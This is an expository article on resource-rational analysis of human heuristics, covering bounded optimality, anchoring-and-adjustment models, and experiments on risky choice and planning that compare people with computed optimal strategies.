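# Resource-rational accounts of human heuristics and what more computing power would buy

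## What does it mean to say that a heuristic makes the best use of a limited brain?

A heuristic is a strategy for judging or choosing that ignores some information or skips some computation. Since the 1970s psychologists have catalogued the errors that human heuristics produce, and they still disagree about what those errors show. According to resource-rational accounts, many of these heuristics are close to the best strategies a human brain could run, given its limited time and computing capacity. Cognitive scientists have developed these accounts mostly since the early 2010s, drawing on older ideas in economics and artificial intelligence. The accounts leave open whether an agent with far more computing power, facing the same problems, would choose much better than people do or hardly better at all.

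*Resource-rational analysis* (Lieder and Griffiths, 2020) gives an example of a heuristic. A player can pick one of seven gambles and wants to win at least $5. She finds that every payoff of the second gamble is between $5.50 and $9.75, so she takes it without looking at the remaining five. Whether she chose well depends on which of several standards we use.

### Standards for a quick choice

The classical standard is expected utility. For each action *a*, the agent weighs the utility *u* of every possible outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome given the action, adds up, and takes the action with the highest total:

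$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a} \int u(o)\, p(o \mid a)\, do$$

An agent that followed this rule exactly would work out all seven gambles. Our player worked out two at most, so if she picked the best one, she was lucky. The formula doesn't account for the time it takes to work out the gambles.

In the 1970s the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman compared people's judgments with this standard, and with logic and probability theory, and found that people fall short in systematic ways. For example, people's estimates drift towards whatever number they had in mind beforehand. Tversky and Kahneman traced such biases to heuristics, which they saw as fast but fallible. On their account, the player has a shortcut that often serves her but sometimes loses her money. Lieder and Griffiths object that this tradition explains behaviour too easily. Researchers have proposed so many heuristics that nobody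 can say in advance which one a person will use in a new situation, and the claim that people's minds are limited fits infinitely many possible minds unless someone states the limits.

In 1955, the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon proposed replacing the all-calculating "economic man" with an agent that had only the information and computing capacity of a real organism. His paper, *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, includes the example of a man selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable, anything above it as satisfactory and anything below it as unsatisfactory. The $15,000 is his aspiration level, and he sells to the first buyer who offers more. This strategy is called satisficing, and the player with the gambles uses it too.

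Simon gave two reasons why a rational seller might accept $16,000 even though $25,000 is a better price. The seller may get offers one at a time and have to answer each before hearing the next, or the extra money may add so little to his satisfaction that a two-valued scale, good enough or not, comes close to the true one. When payoffs really do have only two values, a searcher who has found a satisfactory option cannot do better by learning more. So if the player cares only about getting her $5, she has maximised expected utility without reading the other five gambles, though they would matter if she wanted as much money as possible.

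Simon tried a search of this kind on two middle-game chess positions. There are roughly 10^24 legal lines of play sixteen moves ahead, eight for each side, and he considered fewer than 100. But he wrote that the approximations organisms use may not be the best even at the level of complexity they can handle. The phrase "bounded rationality" appeared two years after the paper, according to Competition Policy International, which reprinted it, and Simon deliberately kept the phrase's meaning loose. In the talk *Humans*, Griffiths (2019) mentions a letter to the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer in which Simon defended the ambiguity as a way to make people think about alternatives.

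John Anderson's rational analysis, from 1990, returned to optimality but relied mainly on the environment to explain behaviour. Griffiths, Lieder and Goodman (2015), in *Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, list his steps: specify the goals of the cognitive system, model the environment to which it has adapted, assume as little as possible about computational limits, derive the best behaviour, compare it with the data, and revise if the predictions are wrong. An analyst using this method might suppose that the player learned her habits in a world where good offers vanish if she hesitates. Lieder and Griffiths credit the approach with good explanations of several biases, including the gambler's fallacy, that make sense given how people's usual surroundings differ from the laboratory. (Ecological rationality, a related school with roots in Simon, holds that a heuristic succeeds because it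 fits the structure of its environment, whatever computing power is available.) Rational analysis can't explain errors that people make because they ran short of computation, since it assumes almost no shortage.

### From the best action to the best program

In artificial intelligence, Horvitz's 1987 paper *Reasoning about Beliefs and Actions under Computational Resource Constraints* considered medical decision systems that had to give advice in real time. For many such problems, the computation needed for a complete probabilistic analysis grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. Horvitz therefore measured the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the decision minus the losses from the computing itself, chiefly from delay. Under time pressure, a crude method can have a higher value than the full analysis, even when it is known to be suboptimal.

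Horvitz called the goal bounded optimality, meaning the highest expected utility a reasoning system can reach given its hardware and the problems it is likely to face. His web page *Bounded optimality* contrasts this with the approach of Simon, who proposed heuristics for limited agents but did not optimise over a whole sequence of challenges.

The definition in general use comes from a slightly later paper, Russell and Subramanian's 1995 *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, which considers several ways a machine might count as rational. A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility. It doesn't need to know what will happen, because it calculates expected utility from its own beliefs, but its calculations must take no time, so it doesn't exist outside trivial environments. A chess program that searches to the end of the game will eventually find the right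 move, but may take perhaps 10^50 times longer than the clock allows. An agent could instead try to choose the best way to think about each decision, but that choice also takes computation and is often harder than the original problem.

Their way out was to stop optimising actions, or thoughts, and optimise programs. Fix a machine *M* and a set of environments **E**. Among all the programs *l* that the machine can run, a bounded-optimal one is

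$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where *V* is the expected utility of what happens when that program runs on that machine in those environments. In words, a program is bounded-optimal if it does at least as well as any other program the same machine could run. Some program always meets this standard, since one of them has to be the best. It may still be a poor performer, if the machine is poor.

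Which program is best for a machine depends on how the machine is limited. Russell and Subramanian use a toy agent with three decision procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and earn expected rewards of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 respectively. They prove that under a fixed deadline, the bounded-optimal program is the best procedure that finishes in time, so a 6-second deadline selects the 5-second procedure. They also prove that when there is no deadline but each second carries a fixed penalty, the best procedure is the one with the highest expected reward after subtracting its total time penalty. In this example, the reward rises by exactly 0.1 per second, so the 7-second procedure is best if the penalty per second is below 0.1, the 2-second procedure is best if it is above 0.1, and the 5-second procedure is never better than both of the others.

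### Lieder and Griffiths's two definitions

Lieder and Griffiths apply bounded optimality to people. They call a mind resource-rational if it is bounded-optimal and the machine it runs on is a human brain. They keep Anderson's method of deriving behaviour from goals and environment. They take from Simon the idea that part of the "environment" is inside the organism, so a strategy must also adapt to slow processing and a small working memory. They treat Tversky and Kahneman's biases as data to explain.

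Their two definitions mirror the deadline and the price. The broader one treats the brain as a fixed capacity and asks for the best mind it can run:

$$m^{*} = \arg\max_{m \in M_B} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, u(\ell_T) \mid E,\ A_t = m(\ell_t) \,\right]$$

Here *M_B* is the set of minds that are biologically feasible for the brain *B*, and *E* is its environment. At each moment *t*, the mind *m* chooses an action *A_t* based on the life history so far. The utility function scores the whole life, up to its unknown end *T*. The feasible minds have a short list of elementary operations, which includes counting and recall but not Bayes' theorem, and each operation takes time. The formula has no separate penalty for thinking, but slow thinking still reduces utility because the environment changes while the mind deliberates.

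Nobody can optimise over a whole lifetime in practice, so the other definition cuts life into episodes and asks for the best heuristic for one decision:

$$h^{*} = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, u(\text{result}) \mid s_0, h, E, B \,\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\, \text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda) \,\right]$$

*H_B* is the set of heuristics the brain can execute, and *s₀* is what the person believes and observes at the start. The heuristic occupies mental resources *ρ* for a time *t_h*. λ, the price of compute, is what the agent gives up for one more unit of thinking. This is mostly time, since time and attention spent on one decision can't be used for later ones. In *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, a summary of his 2018 doctoral thesis, Lieder writes the same idea more simply as expected reward minus the product of expected time and the value of a unit of time.

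In Lieder and Griffiths's view, people picking a gamble use a rule that evolution, learning and childhood development have already mostly worked out, rather than solving the equation in their heads. They compare this with the economist George Stigler's 1961 model, in which a shopper weighs the cost of visiting another shop against the money she might save there. Stigler's model includes the cost of gathering information but not the cost of thinking about it, and it assumes the shopper does the optimising herself.

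Another version of the formula replaces the true environment with an average over all the environments that fit what the person has had a chance to learn. Even then, Lieder and Griffiths do not expect people's heuristics to match the formula perfectly, because the processes that shape heuristics are also limited. They say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are, and they offer the framework more as a method for building models than as a judgment of human reason.

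### The returns curve and the two gaps

Compute, in what follows, is the amount of computation an agent spends, whether one counts it in mental steps, seconds of thought or machine operations. The returns curve, V(c), is the best expected result that any available strategy can reach with c units of it:

$$V(c) = \max_{h \,:\, \text{compute}(h) \le c} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\, u(\text{result}) \,\right]$$

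The seven gambles can serve as an example, with invented numbers. Working out what one gamble is worth takes one unit of compute. Before examining any gamble, the player knows only that each is worth between $0 and $10, with all values equally likely. She wants as much money as she can get, and she may take a gamble she hasn't examined, which is worth $5 on average.

| Gambles examined (c) | V(c), in dollars | V(c) after a charge of 0.50 per gamble |
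|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 6.25 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 7.08 | 6.08 |
| 3 | 7.66 | 6.16 |
| 4 | 8.06 | 6.06 |
| 5 | 8.36 | 5.86 |
| 6 | 8.58 | 5.58 |
| 7 | 8.75 | 5.25 |

Suppose the player has time to examine only three gambles. The best she could average is V(3), or $7.66, but she sometimes forgets the first gamble by the time she reaches the third, and averages $7.40. The 26-cent difference is her *shortfall within limits*, the gap between what people achieve and the best their own brains could achieve. An agent with unlimited computation would examine all seven gambles and average $8.75, though it still wouldn't know how the chosen gamble would turn out. The $1.09 between $7.66 and $8.75 is the *cost of the limits*, the gap between the best a limited brain could achieve and the best possible with unlimited computation. A test against expected utility theory measures only the total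 gap of $1.35, so it can't show how much of it comes from the player's forgetting and how much from her limited time.

Suppose the player has no deadline but pays 50 cents for each look. If she fixes the number of looks beforehand, she should choose three, and will clear $6.16 on average. She can do better by deciding as she goes. When the best gamble so far is worth $6.84, one more look adds 50 cents on average, exactly what it costs, so she should take the first gamble worth at least that much. This rule is satisficing, with an aspiration level set by the price of a look. She examines just under three gambles on average, ends up with one worth about $8.25, and clears $6.78 after paying for her looks. No other rule does noticeably better. A player who always examines all seven gambles always gets the best one, but clears only $5.25. Her shortfall within limits is $1.53, all of it from paying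 for too many looks.

If computation were free, a player would keep the full $8.75, which is $1.97 more than she nets with the best rule when computation is charged for. Of that gain, $1.47 is the charge she no longer pays. The other 50 cents comes from choosing a better gamble, and only this part measures how much better a more powerful mind would choose.

### Four ways to have more compute

"More compute" can mean several things that affect different parts of these formulas. Horvitz already counted processor speed, a machine's instruction set and the effort of acquiring knowledge as resources, along with time and memory. One could extend all of these by spending money.

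The simplest extension is to let the player think longer on the same machine. She moves further along the curve but still pays λ at every step. Going from three gambles to four gains her 41 cents and costs her 50, so if λ was set correctly, being allowed to think longer is worth nothing to her.

Faster thinking uses up less valuable time at each step. If the player works twice as fast, a look costs 25 cents instead of 50. The best fixed number of looks then rises from three to five, and her net winnings rise from $6.16 to $7.11. A faster thinker also loses less when the world changes while they are thinking.

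More memory or more parallel processing lets an agent run strategies it had no room for before. Lieder and Griffiths note that a memory strategy tuned to a span of seven items might be disastrous for someone who can hold only four. A player who forgets the first gamble by the third has too little memory for the strategy, and extra time won't fix that. Parallel processing helps when the work can be divided. Seven examiners could each take one of seven gambles, but they couldn't share out a chain of reasoning in which every step needs the result of the one before.

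A system can also learn beforehand. Horvitz suggested that it could use idle time to work out and store answers it would probably need later. In people, evolution and practice have already done much of this work. The political scientist Robert Axelrod suggested to Griffiths that someone who has learned calculus can think about rates of change in ways that a novice cannot. Griffiths agreed that teaching can change which computations a person can perform, and therefore which strategies they can use. The corresponding distinction in AI is between training compute and inference-time compute, which a model uses to answer a question. Of the four, learning is the hardest to credit to computing alone, because a learner also takes in facts about the world. For example, a player who has learned that this casino puts its best gamble in sixth place needs only one look and very little compute.

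The limited evidence that people are resource-rational concerns how far they fall short of the best program that their own brains, or a model of their brains, could run. Lieder and Griffiths point out that even if human heuristics were optimal for the brains that run them, one could still ask whether evolution should have equipped people with better brains. They suggest weighing the metabolic energy a larger or faster brain would need against the decisions it would improve. An agent that does not run on a brain has different resource requirements and its own position on the curve relating computing power to decision quality. If people fall only slightly short of the best their brains allow, what follows about how much their brains' limits worsen their decisions?

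## How is the best heuristic for a limited mind worked out?

Before anyone can measure how far people fall short of the best their brains allow, they need to know what that best is. Lieder and Griffiths propose finding it in five steps, which they call resource-rational analysis:

1. Describe the problem that some part of the mind solves, and its ideal solution.
2. Posit the mental operations that could approximate this solution, what they cost, and how much a more accurate answer is worth.
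3. Find the algorithm that makes the best trade-off between accuracy and cost.
4. Compare the algorithm's predictions with what people do and how long they take.
5. Where the predictions fail, revise the problem or the assumed operations and costs, then repeat.

The analyst models the mind's limits at the second step, where she also makes most of her guesses. She can stop once the predictions are accurate enough. She can also stop while people still differ substantially from the predictions, provided she has made a reasonable attempt to model their limits from the available evidence. In that case, she has found that people do worse than their limits allow.

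### Thinking as a decision problem

To find the best algorithm, the analyst treats thinking itself as a series of decisions. The states in this decision problem are the agent's beliefs. In each state the agent can perform a computation, which costs something and changes its beliefs, or it can stop and take whichever option now looks best. If *b* stands for its current beliefs, the most it can expect is

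$$W(b) = \max\left\{ \max_{a} \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid b],\;\; \max_{k} \left( \mathbb{E}[W(b') \mid b, k] - \text{cost}(k) \right) \right\}$$

The first term is what the agent gets by stopping now and taking the best action *a*. The second is what it gets by performing computation *k*, arriving at new beliefs *b′*, and continuing as well as possible from there. The agent should stop when no further computation is worth the resources it uses.

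Suppose one option is worth 0 for sure, and the other is worth +10 or −10 with equal chance. Looking reveals the second option's value but takes 1 off the payoff. An agent that chooses without looking averages 0 whichever option it takes. If it looks, half the time it finds +10 and takes it, and half the time it finds −10 and takes the sure 0. That averages 5, so the net gain from looking is 5 − 1 = 4. With stakes of ±1, looking improves the choice by only 0.5, which is less than the 1 it takes off, so the agent should choose without looking. Looking breaks even at stakes of ±2.

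Looking helps only if it might change the agent's choice, so high stakes alone don't justify it. If the agent is 95% sure that the risky option is worth +10 rather than −10, taking it without looking yields 9 on average. Looking first would raise the average to 9.5, since the agent would avoid the rare loss, but the extra 0.5 is less than the penalty for looking.

In these examples the agent has at most one computation to consider. When there are many, the value of the first can depend on which others will follow. Lieder and Griffiths describe a shortcut proposed by the economists Gabaix and Laibson, in which the agent judges each computation only by the immediate improvement it brings, minus its cost. This shortcut can fail. Suppose the risky option pays +10 if two hidden switches are in the same position and −10 if they aren't, and looking at either switch costs 1. The first look alone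 reveals nothing useful, so a short-sighted agent stops at once and averages 0, while an agent that plans two looks ahead averages 5 − 2 = 3. But people may well be short-sighted in this way, since Gabaix and colleagues found that the shortcut correctly predicted people's suboptimal search for information in a simple choice task.

### Why the best stopping point leaves a bias

Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked participants whether the United Nations had more or fewer African members than the number on the wheel. The participants then estimated how many there were, and their estimates leaned towards the wheel's number. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from a number they have in mind, the anchor, and adjust it, usually by too little.

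Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman, in *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, asked whether adjusting too little could be the best use of limited time. In their model, a person estimates an unknown quantity and faces a penalty that grows with both her error and the time she takes. One of their examples is how long Mars takes to orbit the sun. Most people don't know this, but they know that the Earth takes 365 days, so they can start from that number.

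The model assumes one mental operation, a small adjustment. The person thinks of a random change to her current estimate and compares the plausibility of the new value with that of the old one. She always moves to a more plausible value, and she moves to a less plausible one with a probability equal to the ratio of its plausibility to the old value's. For example, she accepts a value half as plausible half the time. This procedure is called the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. After enough steps, her estimate is a random draw from her beliefs about the quantity, regardless of where she started.

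Before that point, her estimates are biased: on average they lie between the anchor and the centre of her beliefs. Lieder and colleagues use a known theorem to show that, under mild conditions, the bias after *i* steps is at most *M rⁱ*, where *M* reflects how far off she started and *r* is a number between 0 and 1. Each step therefore removes a fixed proportion of whatever bias remains, which is less and less in absolute terms, while every step costs the same amount *c*. Treating the bound as exact, the person wants to minimise *M rⁱ + c i*. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best stopping point *i\** and the bias *b\** that remains there:

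$$b^{*} = \frac{c}{\ln(1/r)}, \qquad i^{*} = \frac{\ln(M/b^{*})}{\ln(1/r)}$$

As long as each step takes some time or effort, *b\** is above zero. Someone who kept adjusting until the bias was gone would put more time or effort into the last steps than the added accuracy justified.

To take some invented numbers, let the anchor be 100 units away from the centre of the person's beliefs, and let each step remove a fifth of the remaining gap. A step costs as much as an error of 2 units. The first step removes 20 units and the second removes 16. The eleventh removes 2.1 and is just worth taking, but the twelfth would remove only 1.7. She should stop after eleven steps with a bias of 8.6 units. Here is how that changes as steps get cheaper:

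| Cost of a step | Best number of steps | Bias that remains | Total cost of the steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 8.6 | 22 |
| 0.2 | 21 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| 0.02 | 31 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

So the model predicts that anchoring nearly disappears as the penalty for each step approaches zero. The remaining bias falls roughly in proportion to the penalty, while the number of steps grows only logarithmically as the penalty shrinks. Making the penalty a hundred times smaller saves this person about 30 units, of which 8.5 come from a better estimate and the rest from the lower penalty for thinking. Even with no penalty, her answer would still be a random draw from her beliefs. Averaging several draws would reduce the randomness but wouldn't add to what she knows about Mars.

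The result depends heavily on how quickly the steps converge. If each step removed only 2% of the gap, the first would remove 2 units and incur a penalty of 2, so she might as well report the anchor. Lieder and colleagues expect the steps to converge more slowly on harder problems, leaving more bias. They also point out that a biased probability hardly matters when someone only has to predict whether an event will happen, unless it falls on the wrong side of 50%.

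In the simulations, the best number of steps was about ten or fewer over a large range of costs. Statisticians often run the algorithm for thousands of steps and throw away the early values, which they call "burn-in", but a person in a hurry would answer during the burn-in.

Lieder and colleagues then compared the model with an experiment by Epley and Gilovich in which 54 people estimated six quantities, among them Mars's orbit and the freezing point of vodka. The model had one fitted parameter, the cost of a step relative to a unit of error, and its adjustments correlated at 0.95 with people's. The fit is good but rests on only six data points, and a proper statistical test was impossible because Epley and Gilovich had not reported standard errors. Lieder and colleagues acknowledged that nobody had yet shown that people's trade-off between time and error was close to optimal, and they called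 for experiments that varied the costs of both directly.

### Predicting when the bus leaves

*Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (Lieder, Griffiths, Huys and Goodman, 2018) reports two such experiments. Online participants predicted when a person waiting at a stop would get on a bus. They saw the timetable, the time the person reached the stop, and ten examples of past departures, so the experimenters controlled what participants knew. They then made 20 predictions in each of four scenarios. A prediction earned up to 100 points. Depending on the scenario, participants lost either nothing or 30 points for each second they took, and either nothing or 10 points for each unit of error. There was no deadline.

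In the first experiment, participants came up with their own anchors, which the researchers inferred from the pattern of errors. In the second, before each prediction, the researchers asked whether the person would leave before or after a particular time, which was either early or late. They excluded people who had misunderstood the task, leaving 24 of 30 participants in the first experiment and 43 of 60 in the second. The table shows how far participants moved from the anchor towards the correct answer, as a percentage of the distance between the two.

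| Costs in the scenario | Own anchor | Provided anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Time free, errors free | 43.6% | 30.0% |
| Time free, errors costly | 57.8% | 44.4% |
| Time costly, errors free | 19.6% | 24.5% |
| Time costly, errors costly | 42.5% | 32.0% |

In both experiments, people adjusted more when errors were penalized and less when taking time was penalized, as the model predicts, and these effects were all statistically significant. In the second experiment, people's predictions also depended on the anchor, averaging 12.1 minutes after an anchor late in the timetable and 10.0 minutes after an early one. Incentives reduced the influence of anchors whether people had generated the anchors themselves or been given them. Earlier researchers had suspected that incentives could do this only for self-generated anchors.

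The penalties shown on the screen explain the sizes of the adjustments less well. When time was penalized and errors were not, someone who cared only about points would have clicked anywhere immediately, but participants still adjusted by about a fifth or a quarter of the distance. When errors were penalized and time was not, the same person would have kept adjusting until it no longer helped, but participants covered only about half the distance.

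One possible reason is that participants valued their time even when the experiment didn't charge for it. In the first experiment, 100 points were worth one cent, so the charge of 30 points per second comes to $10.80 an hour. A participant who valued her time at about that rate would have felt a similar cost in the scenarios with no charge for time.

The measure of adjustment is another reason for caution. Lieder and colleagues estimated adjustment from how steeply people's predictions rose with the actual departure times. But the experimenters drew those times at random, so even a perfect forecaster could not have tracked them minute for minute, and would have scored below 100%. Careless clicking would also lower the score, although they report that formal comparisons with rival models favoured their own. So the experiments are good evidence that people respond to the costs of time and error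 in the right direction, but weak evidence that they stop adjusting at the best point. Because each cost had only two levels, the results also can't show whether people trade time against error gradually or switch between a fast and a slow mode of thinking.

### Can a model of this kind fail?

An analyst facing those numbers might take the fifth step and improve the fit by adding a private cost of time to the model, along with some pride in being accurate. But the same freedom could make almost any model fit. In the invented example above, a person who stops after three steps, with a bias of 51 units, has behaved optimally if each step costs her between 10.2 and 12.8 units. Some such cost exists for any stopping point, so an analyst who chooses the cost after seeing the behaviour can always find that the behaviour was optimal. In their first anchoring paper, Lieder and colleagues present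 this as a useful feature, since the framework can find the constraints under which a given mental process would be the best one.

Critics raised the problem in the commentaries published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. One argued that for most laboratory tasks it isn't hard to find assumptions that make people look nearly rational. People who put too little weight on probabilities they have been told, for example, might be making the best decisions they can with a distorted idea of the probabilities, or poor decisions with a less distorted one. He thought claims about human rationality needed models fixed in advance, with no free parameters, and that very few published models met that standard.

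In the anchoring work, the data constrain the cost of thinking only loosely. Epley and Gilovich found that participants adjusted their estimates less when they had to remember eight letters at the same time. Lieder and colleagues' first model explained this with a cost per step of 0.31 for people who were remembering letters and 0.18 for people who weren't. A later version of the model, fitted to what appears to be the same experiment, put the costs at 0.0458 and 0.00003. The cost is higher for people remembering letters in both versions, but it is less than twice as high in the first and about 1,500 times as high in the second.

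In their reply, Lieder and Griffiths repeat the article's point that they are offering a method, not a judgment of how rational people are. They add that the method already guards against just-so stories, because researchers must base the limits they assume on evidence or test them. One group of commentators, Bates and colleagues, wants a stricter rule that every limit be expressed as a channel capacity, a cap on how much information a system can carry. Lieder and Griffiths decline, arguing that a shortage of time is a different kind of limit from a small working memory.

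The reply is a reasonable defence of the method, but it means that a good fit is not, by itself, evidence that people are near their best. Some conclusions drawn from these models go further. Lieder (2018), in *Beyond bounded rationality*, concludes that human cognition "is not fundamentally irrational", while estimating that people's decisions are at most 88% as resource-rational as they could be.

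The distinction also matters for what more computing power would achieve. If the time for each step is worth about 11 units to the person who stopped after three, she did as well as her limits allow, and faster steps would let her take more of them. If that time is worth only 2 units, she should have taken eleven steps, and stopping early left her about 27 units worse off, even after counting the time she saved. If she stopped early out of habit, a faster brain would give her the same poor estimate sooner. An analyst who infers the value of her time from her behaviour can't tell which case applies.

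To test a model, researchers have to estimate the cost of time independently of the behaviour they are predicting. They could estimate it in one condition and predict behaviour in another with no further fitting, or separately measure how much money participants would give up to save a second. The anchoring model would be in doubt if people adjusted no further when errors became more expensive, or if their adjustments jumped between two levels while the experimenter gradually raised the price of time.

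Another way to test the model is to derive a strategy nobody had thought of and check whether people use it. Lieder's thesis describes a method for having a computer derive the best heuristic from a description of the task and the mind's limits. For choices among bets, the method produced a heuristic that was new to researchers, which is to look only at what each bet pays in the most probable outcome and take the first bet whose payoff is high enough. According to Lieder and Griffiths, a follow-up experiment found that people used this heuristic specifically on the kinds of problem for which it was the best available. If people had ignored it there, or used it just as often elsewhere, that would have counted against the model.

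Some tasks determine how much reward a person loses by thinking longer. In one common experiment, people judge whether more dots on a screen are moving left or right, and they complete as many rounds as they can to earn as much as possible per second. Spending longer on one judgment delays the next reward, so researchers can use a model to calculate the best time to decide without guessing how heavily to penalize thinking time. Lieder and Griffiths report that people decide later than this, after gathering too much evidence.

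## How close do people come to the best their brains could do?

Holmes and Cohen found that people take too long to decide about the moving dots, which lowers their earnings. A hidden dislike of effort doesn't easily explain this, because it should make people decide sooner, but a strong dislike of being wrong could. With gambles, people instead look at too little information, and in the largest experiment of this kind they earned only a little more than half the points they could have.

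### Choosing among gambles

Krueger, Callaway and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, asked 2,368 people online to choose one of six gambles in each of twenty rounds. A gamble's payoff depended on which of four colours came up when the computer drew a ball from a bin. Participants knew how many of the 100 balls had each colour, but the payoffs were hidden in a grid of 24 cells, which they had to click to open. Each click took away between 0 and 8 points, depending on the condition. The researchers also varied the size of the payoffs and how evenly the balls were split among the colours, making fifty conditions in all, with about 47 people in each. The clicks stand in for steps of thought, so the researchers could see the steps in each person's strategy and knew the penalty for each one.

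For each condition, a computer derived a strategy by treating thinking as a series of decisions, as in the previous section. It rated every possible click by mixing three estimates of the click's value. The first was the value if the player chose a gamble immediately afterwards, which is too low because later clicks might help. The second was the value if she went on to learn everything about all six gambles, which is too high. The third, in between, was the value if she learned everything about only the gamble she was clicking on. The computer tried 500 mixtures per condition and ran each through 10,000 simulated rounds. The resulting strategy is very good but not provably the best, so people's true shortfall could be somewhat larger than the experiment suggests.

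The computer's strategies fell into four types:

- Open nearly every cell and work out what each gamble is worth.
- Compare all six gambles on the most probable colour and ignore the rest.
- Go through the payoffs for the most probable colour and take the first gamble that pays enough, which is the new heuristic mentioned earlier.
- Start with the most probable colour, then check the second most probable colour for the gambles that look promising.

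People used all four types and mostly switched between them in the right direction. When clicks cost more, both people and the computer turned to the types that needed fewer clicks. When the stakes rose, both opened more cells. But people sometimes picked a gamble without opening any cells, which the computer never did.

After fees, participants earned 57.1% of the points that the computer's strategies earned. An earlier estimate for choices of this kind put people at no more than 88%, so they came in far below that ceiling. To find out where the points went, Krueger and colleagues used a slightly different measure, which ignores the fees and looks only at how good the chosen gambles were. On that measure people reached 60.9% of the computer's level, and the gap has four parts:

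| Source of the loss | Share of the gap |
|---|---|
| Using a worse strategy than the computer's in that round | 63.0% |
| Opening fewer cells, as if each click cost another 2.1 points | 23.0% |
| Using the right type of strategy but carrying it out badly | 7.2% |
| Not taking the gamble that looked best after the clicks | 6.8% |

Part of this gap may come from the limits of people's brains. The fee covers only the click, but people also have to read the number, weigh it by its probability and remember which gamble it belongs to. If that effort is really equivalent to losing 2.1 points per cell, they were right to open fewer cells, and the 23% is due to their brains' limits. In that case, they reached about two-thirds of what was possible for them. But the researchers chose the figure of 2.1 to match how much people clicked, and they point out that people may look less than they should. The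 abstract of the published version, *Identifying Resource-Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice* (2024), still reports that people don't fully exploit the structure of the environment, but omits the preprint's claim that they collect too little information.

The rounds in which people guessed are harder to excuse. Those in which some looking would have been worthwhile account for 37% of the whole gap. The payoffs averaged zero, so a guess earned nothing on average, while the typical participant made a bonus of $3.25 in about ten minutes, or roughly $19 an hour. A person who guessed to save time was giving up a good rate of pay. Some may have disliked the task enough to make that worthwhile, though boredom seems at least as likely. Excluding the 394 participants who guessed in more than half of their rounds, the others reached 71.2% of the computer's level.

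Another reason for caution about the match between people's heuristics and the computer's is that they used each of the four types at similar rates in each condition, but often in different rounds. Their round-by-round agreement on strategy was 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so a population can have roughly the right mix of heuristics even when its members often pick the wrong one.

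### Planning a route

People did better in a planning task that several of the same researchers designed. Ninety-five participants moved a cartoon spider three steps through a web, where each stop added or took away 5 or 10 points. They could look ahead by clicking on a stop, but every click made them wait three seconds. Although the web had only eight routes, there were over 2.7 billion possible sequences of clicks, many of them poor ways to plan.

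Participants earned 4.94 points a round more than they would have by clicking at random, and 0.92 points less than they would have by making the best use of the same number of clicks. They therefore got about 84% of the possible gain over random clicking. This is impressive, but the benchmark doesn't test whether they planned the right amount. Someone who always clicked once, in a sensible place, would score almost perfectly on it, even if one click was far too few.

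In two further experiments, with about 300 people each, participants adapted their search order to the web. When the large gains and losses lay one step away, they compared the first stops on several routes. When the large values lay at the far end, they followed one route to its end or, if the rules let them click anywhere, began with the final stops.

Participants also followed routes in order more often than the best strategy does. When all stops were equally variable and participants could click anywhere, 92% of their clicks opened a stop that came right after one already opened, compared with 76% for the best strategy. This habit hurt their performance very little in this web. It probably serves people well elsewhere, since they often can't tell where a road leads without following it.

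The shortcut of judging each look only by its immediate benefit predicted people's behaviour in Gabaix and colleagues' task, but here it generally earned few points and predicted people's clicks poorly. Participants seem to have planned further ahead. This was easier because every value they opened stayed on the screen, so they didn't have to hold a half-finished plan in mind.

Russek and colleagues compared how long online chess players thought about each position with how much additional computation would have improved the move, and found that players spent more time where it would have helped more. Like the people predicting when a bus would leave, they adjusted their thinking in the right direction. To know whether they spent the right amount of time, we'd have to know how much each second would have helped them later in the game.

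### Teaching better strategies to the same brains

When people fall short of a computed strategy, it may always be because the strategy demands something their brains can't do. One way to test this is to teach them the strategy. Callaway, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging artificial intelligence to improve people's planning strategies*, used a similar web in which the stakes grew with distance. Players could gain or lose up to 4 virtual dollars at the first stop, up to 8 at the second, and either 24 or 48 at the third. Opening a stop cost one dollar.

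The best strategy for this web is to look at the final stops first and, on finding a 48, go straight there without checking anything along the way. If no 48 turns up, the best strategy is to go to the best final stop or, if several are tied for best, to work backwards from them until one route is ahead.

The researchers gave 151 people ten rounds of practice and then a test of twenty rounds. One group practised without feedback. Another learned whether their first move had been in the right direction. A third got feedback on how they had planned. After a poor click, the program highlighted the stops they should have opened and made them wait, with longer waits for worse mistakes. If they set off without looking at any stops, they had to wait 42 seconds.

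The group without feedback averaged 77.0 in the test, on a scale where choosing a route at random scores 0 and the best strategy scores 100. Feedback on moves didn't help (73.5), but feedback on planning raised the average to 94.4. People couldn't gain time by rushing, because anyone who planned for less than seven seconds had to wait out the rest. So the value of time doesn't explain why the other two groups did worse.

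The scores behind the average of 77 clustered at two levels, and people who started from the final stops scored about 67 points more than people who didn't. Without feedback, participants started there in about two-thirds of the test rounds. Taken at face value, these figures imply that people who had found the strategy scored close to 100, and those who hadn't scored about a third of that. People who thought of the strategy could carry it out almost perfectly, so the shortfall came from not having thought of it. People in every group gradually discovered it as they played, so more practice would presumably have closed some of the gap without a tutor.

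Callaway and colleagues repeated the comparison in other settings. The table's last column shows the proportion of the untutored group's shortfall that disappears with tutoring.

| Test | People per group | No feedback | Feedback on planning | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web with the largest stakes at the end | about 50 | 77.0 | 94.4 | 76% |
| Web with equal stakes throughout | about 60 | 59.0 | 77.2 | 44% |
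| Five-step flight plan, straight after training | about 100 | 57.5 | 74.6 | 40% |
| Five-step flight plan, a day after training | about 80 | 57.6 | 81.2 | 56% |
| Road trip with hotel prices to look up | about 240 | 43.9 | 52.2 | 15% |

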